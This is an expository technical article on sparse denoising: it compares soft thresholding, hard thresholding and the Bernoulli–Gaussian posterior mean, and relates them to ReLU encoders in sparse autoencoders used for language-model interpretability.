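# Soft Thresholding, Posterior-Mean Denoising and Sparse-Autoencoder Activations for Sparse Signals

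## What do the estimators estimate, and what is shrinkage?

Sparse denoising is the problem of recovering numbers that are mostly zero from noisy measurements. For example, a photograph written as a sum of wavelets (short, localised waves) has a few large coefficients where the edges are and many close to zero, while camera noise affects all of them equally. Signal processing has long handled this with thresholding rules, which set small readings to zero and keep large ones, sometimes after reducing them. Since about 2023, researchers have also used these rules in sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to break a language model's internal state into separate, interpretable features. A thresholding rule can correctly detect that a number is nonzero but still get its size wrong. Shrinkage is a systematic error of this kind, in which nonzero values come out too small.

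### One number, one noisy reading

The whole problem fits into a single unknown number X and a single reading of it,

Y = X + σZ,

where Z is standard normal noise and σ sets its size. Montanari (2010), in *Graphical Models Concepts in Compressed Sensing*, reduces the recovery of long sparse vectors to this scalar case, and remarks that even here many questions are open.

A signal X is sparse if it usually equals zero. In the Bernoulli–Gaussian model, X is 0 with probability 1 − ε, and with probability ε it comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s. Statisticians call the zero part the spike and the Gaussian part the slab. Only ε and the signal-to-noise ratio s/σ matter, because dividing every quantity by σ only changes the units.

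If ε = 0.05 and σ = 1, 95% of readings are pure noise. With s = 3, about a quarter of the nonzero values are smaller in magnitude than one standard deviation of the noise, and no rule can reliably find them. With s = 10, that share falls to 8%, and most nonzero values are much larger in magnitude than the noise.

A denoiser is any function η(y) that turns a reading into an estimate of X. The usual score is the mean squared error (MSE), the average of (η(Y) − X)² over both signal and noise. The posterior mean, which is the average value of X given the reading, has the smallest possible MSE. Computing it requires knowing how the signal is distributed, whereas thresholding rules require only a threshold.

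### Why a biased estimate can be the better one

Hold the true value fixed at x and let only the noise vary. The estimate then has some average value, and its MSE splits into two parts:

MSE = (average estimate − x)² + variance of the estimate.

The mean squared error (MSE) of an estimate is its squared bias plus its variance. Bias is the error that remains after averaging the estimate over many repetitions, and variance measures the estimate's scatter around its own average. The estimator η(y) = y, which returns the observation unchanged, has no bias and variance σ², so its MSE is σ² whatever x is.

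Multiplying the reading by a factor c slightly below 1 makes the average estimate cx, so the squared bias is (1 − c)²x², and the variance drops to c²σ². Moving c from 1 to 0.99 adds 0.0001x² of squared bias and removes about 0.02σ² of variance. For c near 1, the added squared bias is proportional to (1 − c)² but the variance removed is roughly proportional to 1 − c, so for any fixed x some shrinkage towards zero lowers the MSE. For x = σ = 1, the best factor is ½, which lowers the MSE from 1 to ½.

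The best factor depends on x, which is unknown, so in practice we use one that works well on average. For the Bernoulli–Gaussian signal, the average of X² is εs², and the best single factor is εs²/(εs² + σ²). At s = 3, this factor is 0.31 and its MSE is 0.31. Always estimating 0 gives an MSE of 0.45, which is still lower than the MSE of 1 from leaving the reading unchanged. At s = 10, the best factor is 0.83 and its MSE is 0.83, compared with 5 for always estimating 0.

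Multiplying every reading by the same factor works poorly because it shrinks large values, which need little correction, by the same proportion as small ones, which are nearly all noise. To measure how much a better rule could gain, Donoho's *De-Noising by Soft-Thresholding* uses an oracle that knows the true value x. The oracle either keeps the reading, with expected squared error σ², or replaces it with zero, with error x². It chooses the smaller error, min(x², σ²). Averaged over the example signal, this is 0.041 at s = 3 and 0.047 at s = 10, far below the single factor's 0.31 and 0.83. The oracle can't be used in practice because it needs the true value, but a threshold on |y| crudely approximates it.

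### Two penalties and the rules they produce

Thresholding rules come from an optimisation that balances keeping the estimate x close to the reading y against a penalty for nonzero x. Of the two common penalties, one grows with the size of x and the other is the same for every nonzero x.

The L1 penalty charges λ for every unit of size:

minimise ½(y − x)² + λ|x|.

If the minimiser is positive, the derivative there is x − y + λ, which is zero at x = y − λ, so this case requires y > λ. By symmetry, a negative minimiser is x = y + λ and requires y < −λ. When |y| ≤ λ, the objective increases in both directions from zero, so the minimiser is 0. This rule, called soft thresholding, sets readings within λ of zero to 0 and moves every other reading towards zero by λ. With λ = 2, a reading of 5 becomes 3, where the objective is 2 + 6 = 8, compared with 10 at x = 5 and 12.5 at x = 0.

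The subtraction happens because the misfit term is flat at x = y. Moving x slightly below y barely increases the misfit but reduces the penalty by λ per unit. The optimum is where these two rates are equal, which is the same distance below y for a reading of 5 as for a reading of 500.

The L0 penalty charges a flat fee for being nonzero, whatever the size:

minimise ½(y − x)² + λ·1[x ≠ 0],

where the bracket equals 1 if x is nonzero and 0 otherwise. If x is nonzero, the fee is already paid and the best choice is x = y, at a total cost of λ. Answering 0 costs ½y². Keeping the reading is cheaper when ½y² > λ, that is, when |y| > √(2λ). This is hard thresholding: zero up to √(2λ), and the reading unchanged beyond it. With λ = 2 the threshold is again 2, but now a 5 stays a 5.

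The factor ½ on the squared error is a convention that many autoencoder papers omit, and omitting it changes the thresholds. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) gives the minimiser of (z − a)² + λ|z| as a soft threshold at λ/2. Without the ½, the L0 penalty gives a hard threshold at √λ. A value of λ from one paper therefore can't be used in another without checking whether both include the ½.

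| Rule | y = 1.5 | y = 2.5 | y = 5 | y = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the reading | 1.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 10 |
| Multiply by 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.78 | 1.55 | 3.1 |
| Soft threshold at 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 3 | 8 |
| Hard threshold at 2 | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 10 |

Rows two and three both show shrinkage. Multiplying by a factor shrinks each value in proportion to its size, while soft thresholding shrinks by a constant. For values far above the threshold, soft thresholding has an average estimate of x − λ (also given in the lecture notes of Tramel, Kumar and colleagues, 2014, in *Statistical Estimation*) and an MSE of σ² + λ². Hard thresholding leaves large values unchanged but is biased near the threshold. When the true value is exactly 2, the observation falls below the threshold half the time, and the average estimate is about 1.4. At a true value of 5, this bias is almost zero.

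A soft threshold at 2 shrinks large values by 2, which raises their MSE from 1 to 5. On a true zero, it cuts the MSE from 1 to about 0.012. The example has nineteen zeros for each nonzero value, so the total expected squared error falls by nearly 19 on the zeros for every 4 it rises on the nonzero values.

Donoho also wanted shrinkage for a reason other than reducing MSE. He was reconstructing curves, and estimators tuned for MSE alone left spurious ripples and blips that a scientist might mistake for real structure. So he asked for estimates that never exceed the true value in size. If the noise is never larger than δ, soft thresholding at δ meets this requirement, because a reading can overshoot the true value by at most δ and the rule subtracts δ. He proved that soft thresholding has the smallest worst-case error of all rules that meet the requirement. Gaussian noise has no upper limit,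 but the largest of n independent draws rarely exceeds σ√(2 log n), so he set the threshold there. A geophysicist worried about false bumps accepts underestimates in exchange for this guarantee, which is much less useful to someone who wants to know how strongly a feature is present.

With Gaussian noise, minimising misfit plus penalty is also the same as finding the most probable x given y, under a prior that the penalty encodes. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) proves this for sparse coding, the vector version of the problem. For the L1 penalty, the prior is a Laplace distribution, with density proportional to exp(−λ|x|/σ²). This distribution peaks at zero but, unlike the Bernoulli–Gaussian, gives no probability to x being exactly zero. Soft thresholding therefore finds the peak of the posterior under the Laplace prior, whereas minimising MSE requires the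 mean of the posterior under the signal's actual distribution, and the two need not agree.

### Signals that cannot be negative

Some sparse quantities are never negative. If we add the constraint x ≥ 0 to the two problems, every negative reading gives 0 and the estimates for positive readings stay the same. The one-sided soft threshold is max(y − λ, 0). The one-sided hard threshold is y if y > √(2λ) and 0 otherwise.

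A rectified linear unit (ReLU) computes max(z, 0), so applying a ReLU to y with a bias of −λ gives the one-sided soft threshold max(y − λ, 0).

### Why a latent reads a sparse number through noise

Interpretability researchers study the activation vector of a language model, the list of numbers that a layer produces for each token of text. A common working hypothesis is that this vector is a sum of features, each with a fixed direction and a size that is zero on most inputs. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) argued that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are only nearly perpendicular, an arrangement the paper called superposition. When one feature is active, others whose directions overlap with it then appear slightly active too, which is called interference.

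Write v for the activation vector, fᵢ for the size of feature i and dᵢ for its direction, a vector of length 1. Projecting v onto dᵢ gives

dᵢ·v = fᵢ + Σ fⱼ(dᵢ·dⱼ) + noise,

with the sum running over all the other features. If the directions were perpendicular, every product dᵢ·dⱼ would be zero and the sum would vanish. With more directions than dimensions that is impossible. The reading of one feature is thus its own value, usually zero, plus a disturbance, which is the form Y = X + σZ with interference in the role of noise.

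Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network on five features in two dimensions, with each feature active on 5% of inputs, and the feature directions formed a regular pentagon. Suppose one feature is active at size 1. Its own reading is 1, its two neighbours at 72° read 0.31, and the two far directions read −0.81. A ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, but it needs a bias of −0.31 to set the neighbours to zero as well. This is soft thresholding, and it shrinks the active feature's reading from 1 to 0.69. The trained networks did use slightly negative biases, and Elhage and colleagues found that they lengthened the feature directions to compensate. Interference also changes the readings of active features. Before the bias, the reading is 1.31 if a neighbour is also active at size 1, and 0.19 if a far feature is active instead.

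In the pentagon, the disturbance takes a few fixed values, so its distribution is far from Gaussian. The scalar model treats it as Gaussian, assuming that many small contributions add up to something close to normal. Whether they do in a real model is an empirical question.

In a real model nobody knows the directions in advance. A sparse autoencoder learns them. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used the basic version on a one-layer transformer whose middle layer had 512 neurons, training on 8 billion activation vectors with between 512 and 131,072 hidden units, or latents. The encoder computes

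f(v) = ReLU(Wₑ(v − b_d) + bₑ),

where each row of the matrix Wₑ produces the reading of one latent, and b_d and bₑ are learned offsets. The decoder then rebuilds v as b_d plus the sum of the decoder directions, each multiplied by its latent's value. The training loss is the squared reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty on the latents. The decoder directions must have fixed length, because otherwise the network could escape the penalty by making every latent tiny and every direction long.

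Bricken and colleagues stress that only sparsity makes it possible to recover thousands of latents from 512 numbers. They chose this simple encoder over stronger iterative methods partly because it handles very large datasets, and partly because they worried that a stronger method might find features that the language model cannot read out.

When the learned directions are perpendicular, the link to the scalar problem is exact because the reconstruction error separates into one squared difference per latent. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* derives max(a − λ/2, 0) as the loss-minimising latent for a non-negative reading a. Overlapping directions break this separation. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) prove that, for features that are simply on or off, no function of a single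 projection of v can equal the probability that a feature is on if its direction partly overlaps another's. The other readings hold information about the source of the interference, which a latent that sees only its own reading cannot use. The best scalar denoiser is therefore the best rule for a one-pass encoder that treats each latent separately, but a method that lets latents compete could in principle do better.

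### Detecting a value and measuring it

*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes deciding whether a feature is active from estimating how large it is, and describes why a ReLU encoder has difficulty doing both. A latent's value before the ReLU is high when its feature is present, and low but not always negative when the feature is absent. The ReLU therefore lets some low positive values through as false positives. Lowering the bias removes them, but it also reduces every true activation by the same amount.

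In the example signal, detection and estimation favor different thresholds. Among 1,000 readings with s = 3, about 50 come from nonzero values. A threshold of 2 keeps 43 readings that are pure noise and only 26 that come from nonzero values, so most of the survivors are false. At a threshold of 3, the false alarms drop to about 3 and the true detections to 17. The higher threshold is better for detection if false alarms matter at all, but under soft thresholding, moving from 2 to 3 shrinks every surviving value by one more noise standard deviation, including values too large to be mistaken for noise. Hard thresholding leaves large values unchanged, but it also keeps a reading of 3.1 at full size, and readings just above the threshold are the survivors most likely to be noise.

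## What is the optimal denoiser for a Bernoulli–Gaussian signal?

With s = 3, a reading of 3.1 comes from a nonzero value 56% of the time and from pure noise 44% of the time. Hard thresholding returns either 0 or 3.1, both poor estimates, while the posterior mean m(y) is 1.55. For the Bernoulli–Gaussian signal, m(y) has a short closed form, and any other rule's distance from m(y) determines its extra error.

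### Why the conditional average has the smallest error

Suppose a denoiser returns the number a whenever the reading is y. The true X still varies from case to case, because many combinations of signal and noise add up to the same y. Write a − X as (a − m(y)) + (m(y) − X) and square it. The cross term averages to zero, since m(y) is by definition the average of X at this reading, which leaves

E[(a − X)² | Y = y] = (a − m(y))² + Var(X | Y = y).

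The variance does not depend on a, so the best choice is a = m(y). Averaging over all readings gives the excess-MSE identity:

MSE(η) = MSE(m) + E[(η(Y) − m(Y))²].

Turek, Yavneh and colleagues (2010), in *On MMSE and MAP Denoising Under Sparse Representation Modeling*, derive the optimal denoiser for vectors with sparse coefficients, but the posterior mean m minimizes mean squared error even without sparsity or Gaussian noise. Any other rule's excess mean squared error is the squared gap between its output and m, averaged over readings in proportion to how often they occur. When s = 3, for example, m is 1.32 at a reading of 3. Returning 0 misses m by 1.32 and returning 3 misses it by 1.68, so 0 is the better of the two, and a soft threshold that returns 1.6 is better than both.

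The identity holds only when m corresponds to the signal's actual distribution, which Montanari distinguishes from the prior an algorithm assumes.

### The formula from Bayes' rule

Let N(y; v) be the density at y of a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance v. If X is zero, the reading is pure noise and has density N(y; σ²). If X comes from the slab, the reading is the sum of two independent Gaussians, so its density is N(y; s² + σ²). Bayes' rule then gives the inclusion probability, the chance that X is nonzero given the reading:

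π(y) = ε N(y; s² + σ²) / [ε N(y; s² + σ²) + (1 − ε) N(y; σ²)].

The odds are easier to interpret:

π(y) / (1 − π(y)) = ε/(1 − ε) · σ/√(s² + σ²) · exp(κy²/(2σ²)),

where κ = s²/(s² + σ²) is the Wiener gain. The first factor is the odds before seeing the reading, 1 to 19 in the example. The second is below 1 because the slab spreads its probability over a wider range than the noise, so it makes any particular small reading less likely. The exponential grows with y² and eventually outweighs both.

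Next, suppose we know that X is nonzero. Its density given y is proportional to exp(−x²/(2s²)) · exp(−(y − x)²/(2σ²)). Completing the square in x turns this into a normal density with mean κy and variance κσ². If X is zero, its mean is of course 0. The posterior mean weights these two means by their probabilities:

m(y) = π(y) · κ · y.

At y = 3 with s = 3, the slab density is 0.0804, about eighteen times the noise density of 0.0044. Zeros are nineteen times as common as nonzero values, so the posterior probability that the signal is nonzero is π(3) = 0.49. The Wiener gain is 0.9, so the estimate would be 2.7 if the signal were known to be nonzero. Multiplying this by π(3) gives a posterior mean of 1.32.

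For a vector with general directions, Turek and colleagues write the posterior mean as a weighted average over every possible set of nonzero coefficients, and thirty directions already allow about a billion sets. If the directions are perpendicular and each coefficient is nonzero independently of the others, the sum separates and the same formula, m(y), applies to each coefficient. An earlier model without this independence fixed the number of nonzero coefficients, which led to a recursive formula that was too unstable for long signals.

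### The formula from the density of the readings

A second derivation starts from p(y), the overall density of the readings. This is the average, over X, of a normal density centred at X with variance σ². Differentiating that normal density with respect to y multiplies it by (X − y)/σ², so

p′(y) = p(y) · (m(y) − y)/σ².

Rearranging gives Tweedie's formula:

m(y) = y + σ² · (d/dy) log p(y).

It holds for any distribution of X, provided the noise is Gaussian. The correction moves each reading towards the side where readings are denser. Ito, Takabe and Wadayama (2018), in *Trainable ISTA for Sparse Signal Recovery*, use this route for the Bernoulli–Gaussian signal, whose readings have density

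p(y) = (1 − ε) N(y; σ²) + ε N(y; s² + σ²).

The logarithm of a normal density with variance v has slope −y/v. For the mixture, the slope is the average of the two slopes, weighted by 1 − π(y) and π(y). Multiplying by σ² and adding y gives

y − (1 − π(y)) y − π(y) y σ²/(s² + σ²) = π(y) κ y,

in agreement with Bayes' rule.

Tweedie's formula uses the prior only through p(y), and with enough readings we can estimate p(y) directly. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner’s Curse* describes this use in genetics. A study that tests many genetic variants and selects those with the largest estimated effects tends to overestimate those effects. The empirical Bayes correction groups the test statistics of all variants into bins, estimates log p from the bins, and moves each statistic by the slope of the estimate. The correction is weakest in the tail, where the largest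 effects are found, because there are few readings there and the estimated slope is noisy.

### The shape of the curve

The posterior mean is nearly flat at zero. With s = 3 its slope there is 0.015, because a reading close to zero is almost certainly noise. It then climbs steeply and smoothly through a transition region around y = 3.02, where π(y) = ½. Differentiating m gives the slope

m′(y) = κπ(y) + κ²y² π(y)(1 − π(y))/σ²,

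which is 2.26 at y = 3, so in this region a change in the reading moves the estimate by more than twice as much. Above about 5, π(y) is practically 1 and the curve becomes a straight line, κy.

The table compares m(y) for s = 3 with soft thresholding at 1.40 and hard thresholding at 3.10. We use 1.40 because it is the minimax soft threshold for ε = 0.05, the safest choice when the signal size is unknown, and 3.10 because it is the hard threshold with the lowest MSE on the s = 3 signal. The last column gives the posterior mean for s = 10.

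| Reading y | π(y), s = 3 | m(y), s = 3 | Soft at 1.40 | Hard at 3.10 | m(y), s = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 2.5 | 0.22 | 0.49 | 1.10 | 0 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 1.32 | 1.60 | 0 | 0.92 |
| 3.5 | 0.80 | 2.54 | 2.10 | 3.50 | 2.40 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 3.45 | 2.60 | 4.00 | 3.70 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 5.40 | 4.60 | 6.00 | 5.94 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 9.00 | 8.60 | 10.00 | 9.90 |

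Ito and colleagues remark that the curve resembles soft thresholding but is differentiable everywhere. The resemblance is loose, since the soft threshold returns more than the optimum between 1.4 and about 3.2, and less from 3.2 to 14. Beyond 14 it returns more again, because it always subtracts 1.4 while the optimal rule subtracts a tenth of the reading, but readings that large almost never occur with s = 3. Hard thresholding is too low just below its threshold and too high everywhere above it, by 0.6 at a reading of 6.

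The optimal rule therefore also shrinks large values, in proportion to their size, because of the slab. If nonzero values typically have size 3, a reading of 6 is more likely to be a smaller value with positive noise than a larger value with negative noise. With s = 10 the factor is 0.99, so the shrinkage is barely visible.

The posterior mean is also zero only when the reading is exactly zero. Johnstone and Silverman (2004), in *Needles and Straw in Haystacks*, point out that it is therefore not a thresholding rule, and that an estimate built from it has essentially no zero entries. Their main estimator is the posterior median, which minimises the average absolute error and is exactly zero over a range of readings. For s = 3, the median is zero for readings between about −3.02 and 3.02, and at a reading of 4 it is 3.55, slightly above the posterior mean. A sparse estimate therefore has a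 higher MSE than the posterior mean, even when the signal is itself sparse.

The formula requires values for ε, s and σ, and the excess-MSE identity gives the increase in MSE from using a wrong value. If the true signal size s is 3 and we use the curve for s = 10, the MSE rises by only about 5%, from 0.118 to about 0.124. The increase is small mostly because the transition regions of the two curves are at nearly the same readings, 3.02 and 3.26.

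### The smallest possible error and its two parts

The minimum MSE is the average of Var(X | Y = y), and this variance has two sources. Even if we know that X is nonzero, its value remains uncertain with variance κσ². We also do not know whether X is nonzero, so its mean is κy with probability π(y) and 0 otherwise, which adds the variance of a weighted coin toss between these two numbers:

Var(X | Y = y) = π(y) κσ² + π(y)(1 − π(y)) κ²y².

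Averaging over readings turns π(y) into ε in the first term, since the inclusion probability must average to the share of nonzero values. The minimum MSE is

εκσ² + E[π(Y)(1 − π(Y)) κ²Y²].

Turek and colleagues interpret the first term as the error in estimating size made by an oracle that is told which values are nonzero, and the second as the additional error from having to detect them. This oracle has less information than Donoho's, which has access to the true value.

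| Signal | Size error | Detection error | Minimum MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 3 | 0.045 | 0.073 | 0.118 |
| s = 10 | 0.050 | 0.045 | 0.095 |

The best single scaling factor has 2.6 times the minimum MSE at s = 3 and almost 9 times the minimum at s = 10. Most of the minimum error at s = 3 is detection error, which better size estimates for clearly detected values could not remove. Detection error falls as s grows because fewer nonzero values are small enough to be mistaken for noise, while the size error levels off at εσ². At s = 100 the total would be about 0.058, against a floor of 0.05.

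The posterior variance also equals σ² times the slope m′(y), so the curve is steepest where the estimate is least certain. At y = 3 the expected squared error is 2.26, more than twice the noise variance. At y = 6 it is 0.90, nearly all of it from uncertainty about the signal's size.

Turek and colleagues bound the ratio of the detection part to the size part at any single reading. The bound is the maximum over t > 0 of 2t/(1 + G·exp(t)), where G is the odds that X is nonzero given a reading of exactly zero. In the example with s = 3, G is 0.0166 and the bound is 4.5, which the ratio reaches at a reading of about 2.7. Averaged over all readings, the ratio is 1.6. The bound grows only logarithmically as nonzero values become rarer.

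They also compare the posterior mean with a rule that first decides whether X is more likely zero or nonzero, then returns 0 or κy accordingly. Picking the single most probable X would always give zero, because zero has positive probability and every other individual value has none. With s = 3, the rule returns 0 for readings up to 3.02 and 0.9y beyond that. By the identity, its excess MSE is about 0.02, for a total near 0.138. Almost all of the excess comes from readings near the threshold, where the posterior mean returns about half of κy and the rule returns either 0 or κy.

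### How the slab sets the treatment of large values

Proportional shrinkage follows from the Gaussian slab. To see what other slabs do, apply Tweedie's formula to the nonzero values alone. Let g be the density of the readings that come from nonzero values. Given that X is nonzero, its posterior mean is

y + σ² · (d/dy) log g(y),

a form that Johnstone and Silverman use for unit noise. The full posterior mean multiplies this by π(y), which tends to 1 for large readings as long as the slab has heavier tails than the noise. In the tail, then, only the slope of log g matters.

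With a Gaussian slab, the slope of log g is −y/(s² + σ²), so the shrinkage grows in proportion to the reading. A Laplace slab with scale b has density proportional to exp(−|x|/b). Far above zero, g decays at the same rate, so the slope settles at −1/b and the rule tends to y − σ²/b, the same constant shrinkage that soft thresholding applies. For σ = 1, a Laplace slab with standard deviation 3 has b = 2.12, and the rule subtracts 0.47 from every large reading. With Cauchy tails, g falls like 1/y², so the slope is −2/y and the shrinkage, 2σ²/y, vanishes as y grows. At a reading of 10 with σ = 1, it is about 0.2.

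In the Laplace case, soft thresholding is too rigid because one number controls both how much it subtracts from large readings and which readings it sets to zero. The optimal denoiser subtracts 0.47 from large readings, an amount that depends on the slab and the noise but not on ε, while π(y) determines which readings shrink close to zero. A soft threshold of 0.47 would match the optimal denoiser on large readings but let through 64% of pure-noise readings. Raising the threshold to 1.40 reduces that to 16%, but then it subtracts about three times as much from large readings as the optimal denoiser does.

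Soft thresholding is closer to the posterior mean when the signal has a Laplace distribution without a spike at zero. *Adaptive Bayesian Denoising for General Gaussian Distributed (GGD) Signals in Wavelet Domain* (Hashemi and Beheshti, 2012) studies signals with density proportional to exp(−(α|x|)^β), where β = 2 is Gaussian, β = 1 is Laplace, and smaller β means heavier tails. For large readings, the slope of the posterior mean is extremely close to 1 for β up to 1, which includes the range for wavelet coefficients of natural images (0.5 to 1). Hashemi and Beheshti argue from this that soft thresholding approximates the optimal rule well for such images. Their best-fitting threshold for the Laplace case is σ² divided by the signal's standard deviation, which is smaller than the tail shrinkage σ²/b by a factor of √2. The fit gives most weight to small values, where the optimal rule shrinks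 less than it does in the tail. The threshold formula is an approximation from a numerical fit over a range of parameters, and it does not describe signals that are exactly zero most of the time, because the model has no spike.

The optimal denoiser has a different shape when the signal is bounded. Montanari plots the posterior mean for a signal that is 0 with probability 0.9 and otherwise +1 or −1. Every estimate is a weighted average of −1, 0 and 1, so the curve flattens out at 1 for large readings, whereas a soft threshold keeps rising. A reading of 3 already gives an estimate of almost exactly 1.

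Johnstone and Silverman exclude Gaussian slabs from their theory to protect against a wrong prior. They require the slope of the slab's log density to stay below a constant Λ in absolute value, which keeps the shrinkage of known nonzero values below Λ for unit noise. If we assume a Gaussian slab with s = 3 and the true value is 30, the rule returns about 27, an error of three noise standard deviations, and the error grows with the true value. A Laplace slab with the same standard deviation gives about 29.5. When the signal is Bernoulli–Gaussian, however, the Gaussian slab is correct, and the slabs their theory allows are less accurate on average.

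Their simulations also show what happens to the posterior mean when the prior is wrong. They placed 50 equal nonzero values among 1,000 numbers, the same 5% as in the running example, added unit noise, and fitted a spike with a Laplace slab to the data. When the nonzero values were 3, the posterior mean had a total squared error of 201 and the posterior median 214. When they were 7, the mean had an error of 85 and the median 73. Because the nonzero values were all equal, they did not follow a Laplace distribution, so the fitted rule was not the true posterior mean and was not guaranteed to have the lowest expected squared error.

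### Signals that cannot be negative

Suppose the nonzero values follow a half-normal distribution, the distribution of |x| when x is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation s. Given a reading and X > 0, X has the same normal distribution as before, with mean κy and variance κσ², but cut off at zero. Writing φ and Φ for the standard normal density and cumulative distribution, and u = √κ·y/σ, the posterior mean is

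m₊(y) = π₊(y) · [κy + √κ·σ·φ(u)/Φ(u)].

The second term in the bracket is the upward correction from cutting off the negative part. The odds corresponding to π₊(y) are the two-sided signal's odds multiplied by 2Φ(u). This factor is close to 2 for clearly positive readings, because the nonzero values are now all positive instead of being split between the two signs. When s = 3, this lowers the reading at which a nonzero value becomes more likely than not from 3.02 to 2.75.

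At readings of 2, 3 and 4, the rule returns 0.30, 1.78 and 3.52, compared with 0.16, 1.32 and 3.45 for the two-sided signal. For large readings, both estimates approach 0.9y. With an exponential slab of scale b, the estimate would approach y − σ²/b instead, as it does with the Laplace slab. The estimate stays positive even for negative readings. It is 0.012 at a reading of 0 and 0.005 at −1, while a ReLU returns exactly 0 at both.

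## How much accuracy does soft thresholding lose?

For the Bernoulli–Gaussian signal with s = 3, the best soft threshold gives an MSE of 0.139, compared with a minimum possible MSE of 0.118. When s = 10, it gives 0.185, compared with a minimum of 0.095. The minimum error falls because a stronger signal is easier to estimate, but soft thresholding's error rises because it subtracts a fixed amount from every reading it keeps. This subtraction matters more when fewer nonzero values are close to the noise.

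### Where the error comes from

Set σ = 1 and let λ be the threshold. A true zero whose reading falls below λ costs nothing. Every other case adds error:

MSE = (1 − ε) A(λ) + ε B(λ) + ε C(λ).

A(λ) is the noise let through on zeros. Noise of size |Z| above the threshold produces an estimate of size |Z| − λ, and averaging its square gives

A(λ) = 2(1 + λ²)Φ(−λ) − 2λφ(λ).

B(λ) is the lost signal. It is the average of X² over nonzero values, with X² replaced by 0 when the reading is at least λ. C(λ) is the error on kept values, which combines the noise in the reading with the subtraction of λ. The contributions in the table are already weighted by ε or 1 − ε, so the three add up to the MSE, apart from rounding.

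| Signal | Threshold | Noise on zeros | Lost signal | Kept values | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 3 | 1 | 0.143 | 0.014 | 0.052 | 0.210 |
| s = 3 | 1.66 | 0.029 | 0.032 | 0.078 | 0.139 |
| s = 3 | 2 | 0.011 | 0.045 | 0.093 | 0.149 |
| s = 3 | 3 | 0.0004 | 0.100 | 0.126 | 0.226 |
| s = 10 | 1 | 0.143 | 0.005 | 0.084 | 0.233 |
| s = 10 | 1.46 | 0.048 | 0.010 | 0.127 | 0.185 |
| s = 10 | 2 | 0.011 | 0.018 | 0.195 | 0.224 |
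| s = 10 | 3 | 0.0004 | 0.046 | 0.360 | 0.406 |

Raising the threshold quickly reduces the noise on zeros, because Gaussian noise rarely exceeds two standard deviations. Above a threshold of 2, almost no noise is left to remove, while the other two errors keep growing. At s = 10, few nonzero values fall below the threshold, and the error on kept values makes up most of the total.

That error is smaller than the sum of the noise and subtraction terms. A value is more likely to pass the threshold when its noise points away from zero, so kept readings are too large on average and subtracting something from them is partly correct. At s = 3 and λ = 1.66, the squared subtraction adds 1.65 to the error per nonzero value, and its partial correction of the noise removes 0.73. At s = 10 and λ = 1.46, the subtraction adds 1.89 and the correction removes only 0.23, because most values pass the threshold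 regardless of their noise.

### One number with two jobs

Because λ controls both the false alarms and the bias on large values, a strict limit on either one raises the MSE. Allowing only 1% of zeros to pass requires λ = 2.58, so large values come out 2.58 too small on average, and at s = 10 the MSE is 0.318, more than three times the minimum. If we instead limit the bias to 0.5, 62% of zeros pass and the MSE is about 0.46.

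The threshold with the lowest MSE is a compromise between removing noise and preserving nonzero values, and it does neither well. At s = 10 it is 1.46, which lets 14% of zeros through. Among 1,000 readings, about 137 zeros and 44 nonzero values pass, so three quarters of the readings that pass are noise. Soft thresholding also shrinks each of the nonzero readings that pass by nearly one and a half noise standard deviations.

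Raising the threshold removes more coefficients but also shrinks the useful ones further. Hagiwara (2016), in *Adaptive scaling for soft-thresholding estimator*, calls this a "dilemma between sparsity and prediction accuracy". In wavelet denoising, choosing the threshold by estimated prediction error therefore tends to keep too many coefficients. The LASSO, which is least-squares regression with an L1 penalty, has the same problem because it reduces to soft thresholding when the regression's inputs are perpendicular.

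### The best threshold for a known signal

To find the best threshold, write the error as η(Y) − X = (η(Y) − Y) + Z. Squaring and averaging this requires the average of Z·η(Y), which Stein's lemma gives for Gaussian Z. It equals the average slope of η, and the slope of a soft threshold is 1 above λ and 0 below it. The result is

MSE = E[min(Y², λ²)] − 1 + 2P(|Y| > λ).

Because X no longer appears in the formula, we can estimate the MSE from the readings and the noise level, without knowing ε or s. We average min(y², λ²) and count how many readings exceed λ. *Bridging between soft and hard thresholding by scaling* (Hagiwara, 2021) gives this estimate for regression with perpendicular inputs, where it is known as Stein's unbiased risk estimate.

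If we raise λ slightly, the first term grows at the rate 2λP(|Y| > λ), because every kept reading loses a little more. The last term falls at the rate 4p(λ), where p is the density of the readings, because fewer readings pass. At the best threshold the two rates are equal:

λ = 2p(λ) / P(|Y| > λ).

At s = 3 and λ = 1.66, 2p(λ) is 0.202 and 12.2% of readings pass, so their ratio is 1.66, which equals λ. At s = 10, more nonzero values lie above any given threshold, so the fraction that passes is larger and the solution falls to 1.46. The soft threshold should therefore be lower when the signal is stronger, even though a higher one would not lose many detections.

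### What remains when the noise is small

As s/σ grows, nearly every nonzero value is much larger than the noise, so the detection error becomes negligible. Only the size error remains, and the posterior mean's MSE tends to εσ².

Soft thresholding still has an MSE of σ² + λ² on each large value, so with λ = ασ its overall MSE divided by σ² tends to

M(ε, α) = ε(1 + α²) + (1 − ε)[2(1 + α²)Φ(−α) − 2αφ(α)].

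With ε = 0.05, the smallest value of M is 0.204, at α = 1.40. The optimal rule's limit is 0.05.

| s/σ | Best threshold | Soft thresholding's MSE/σ² | Minimum MSE/σ² | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.66 | 0.139 | 0.118 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 1.46 | 0.185 | 0.095 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 1.40 | 0.202 | 0.058 | 3.5 |
| limit | 1.40 | 0.204 | 0.05 | 4.1 |

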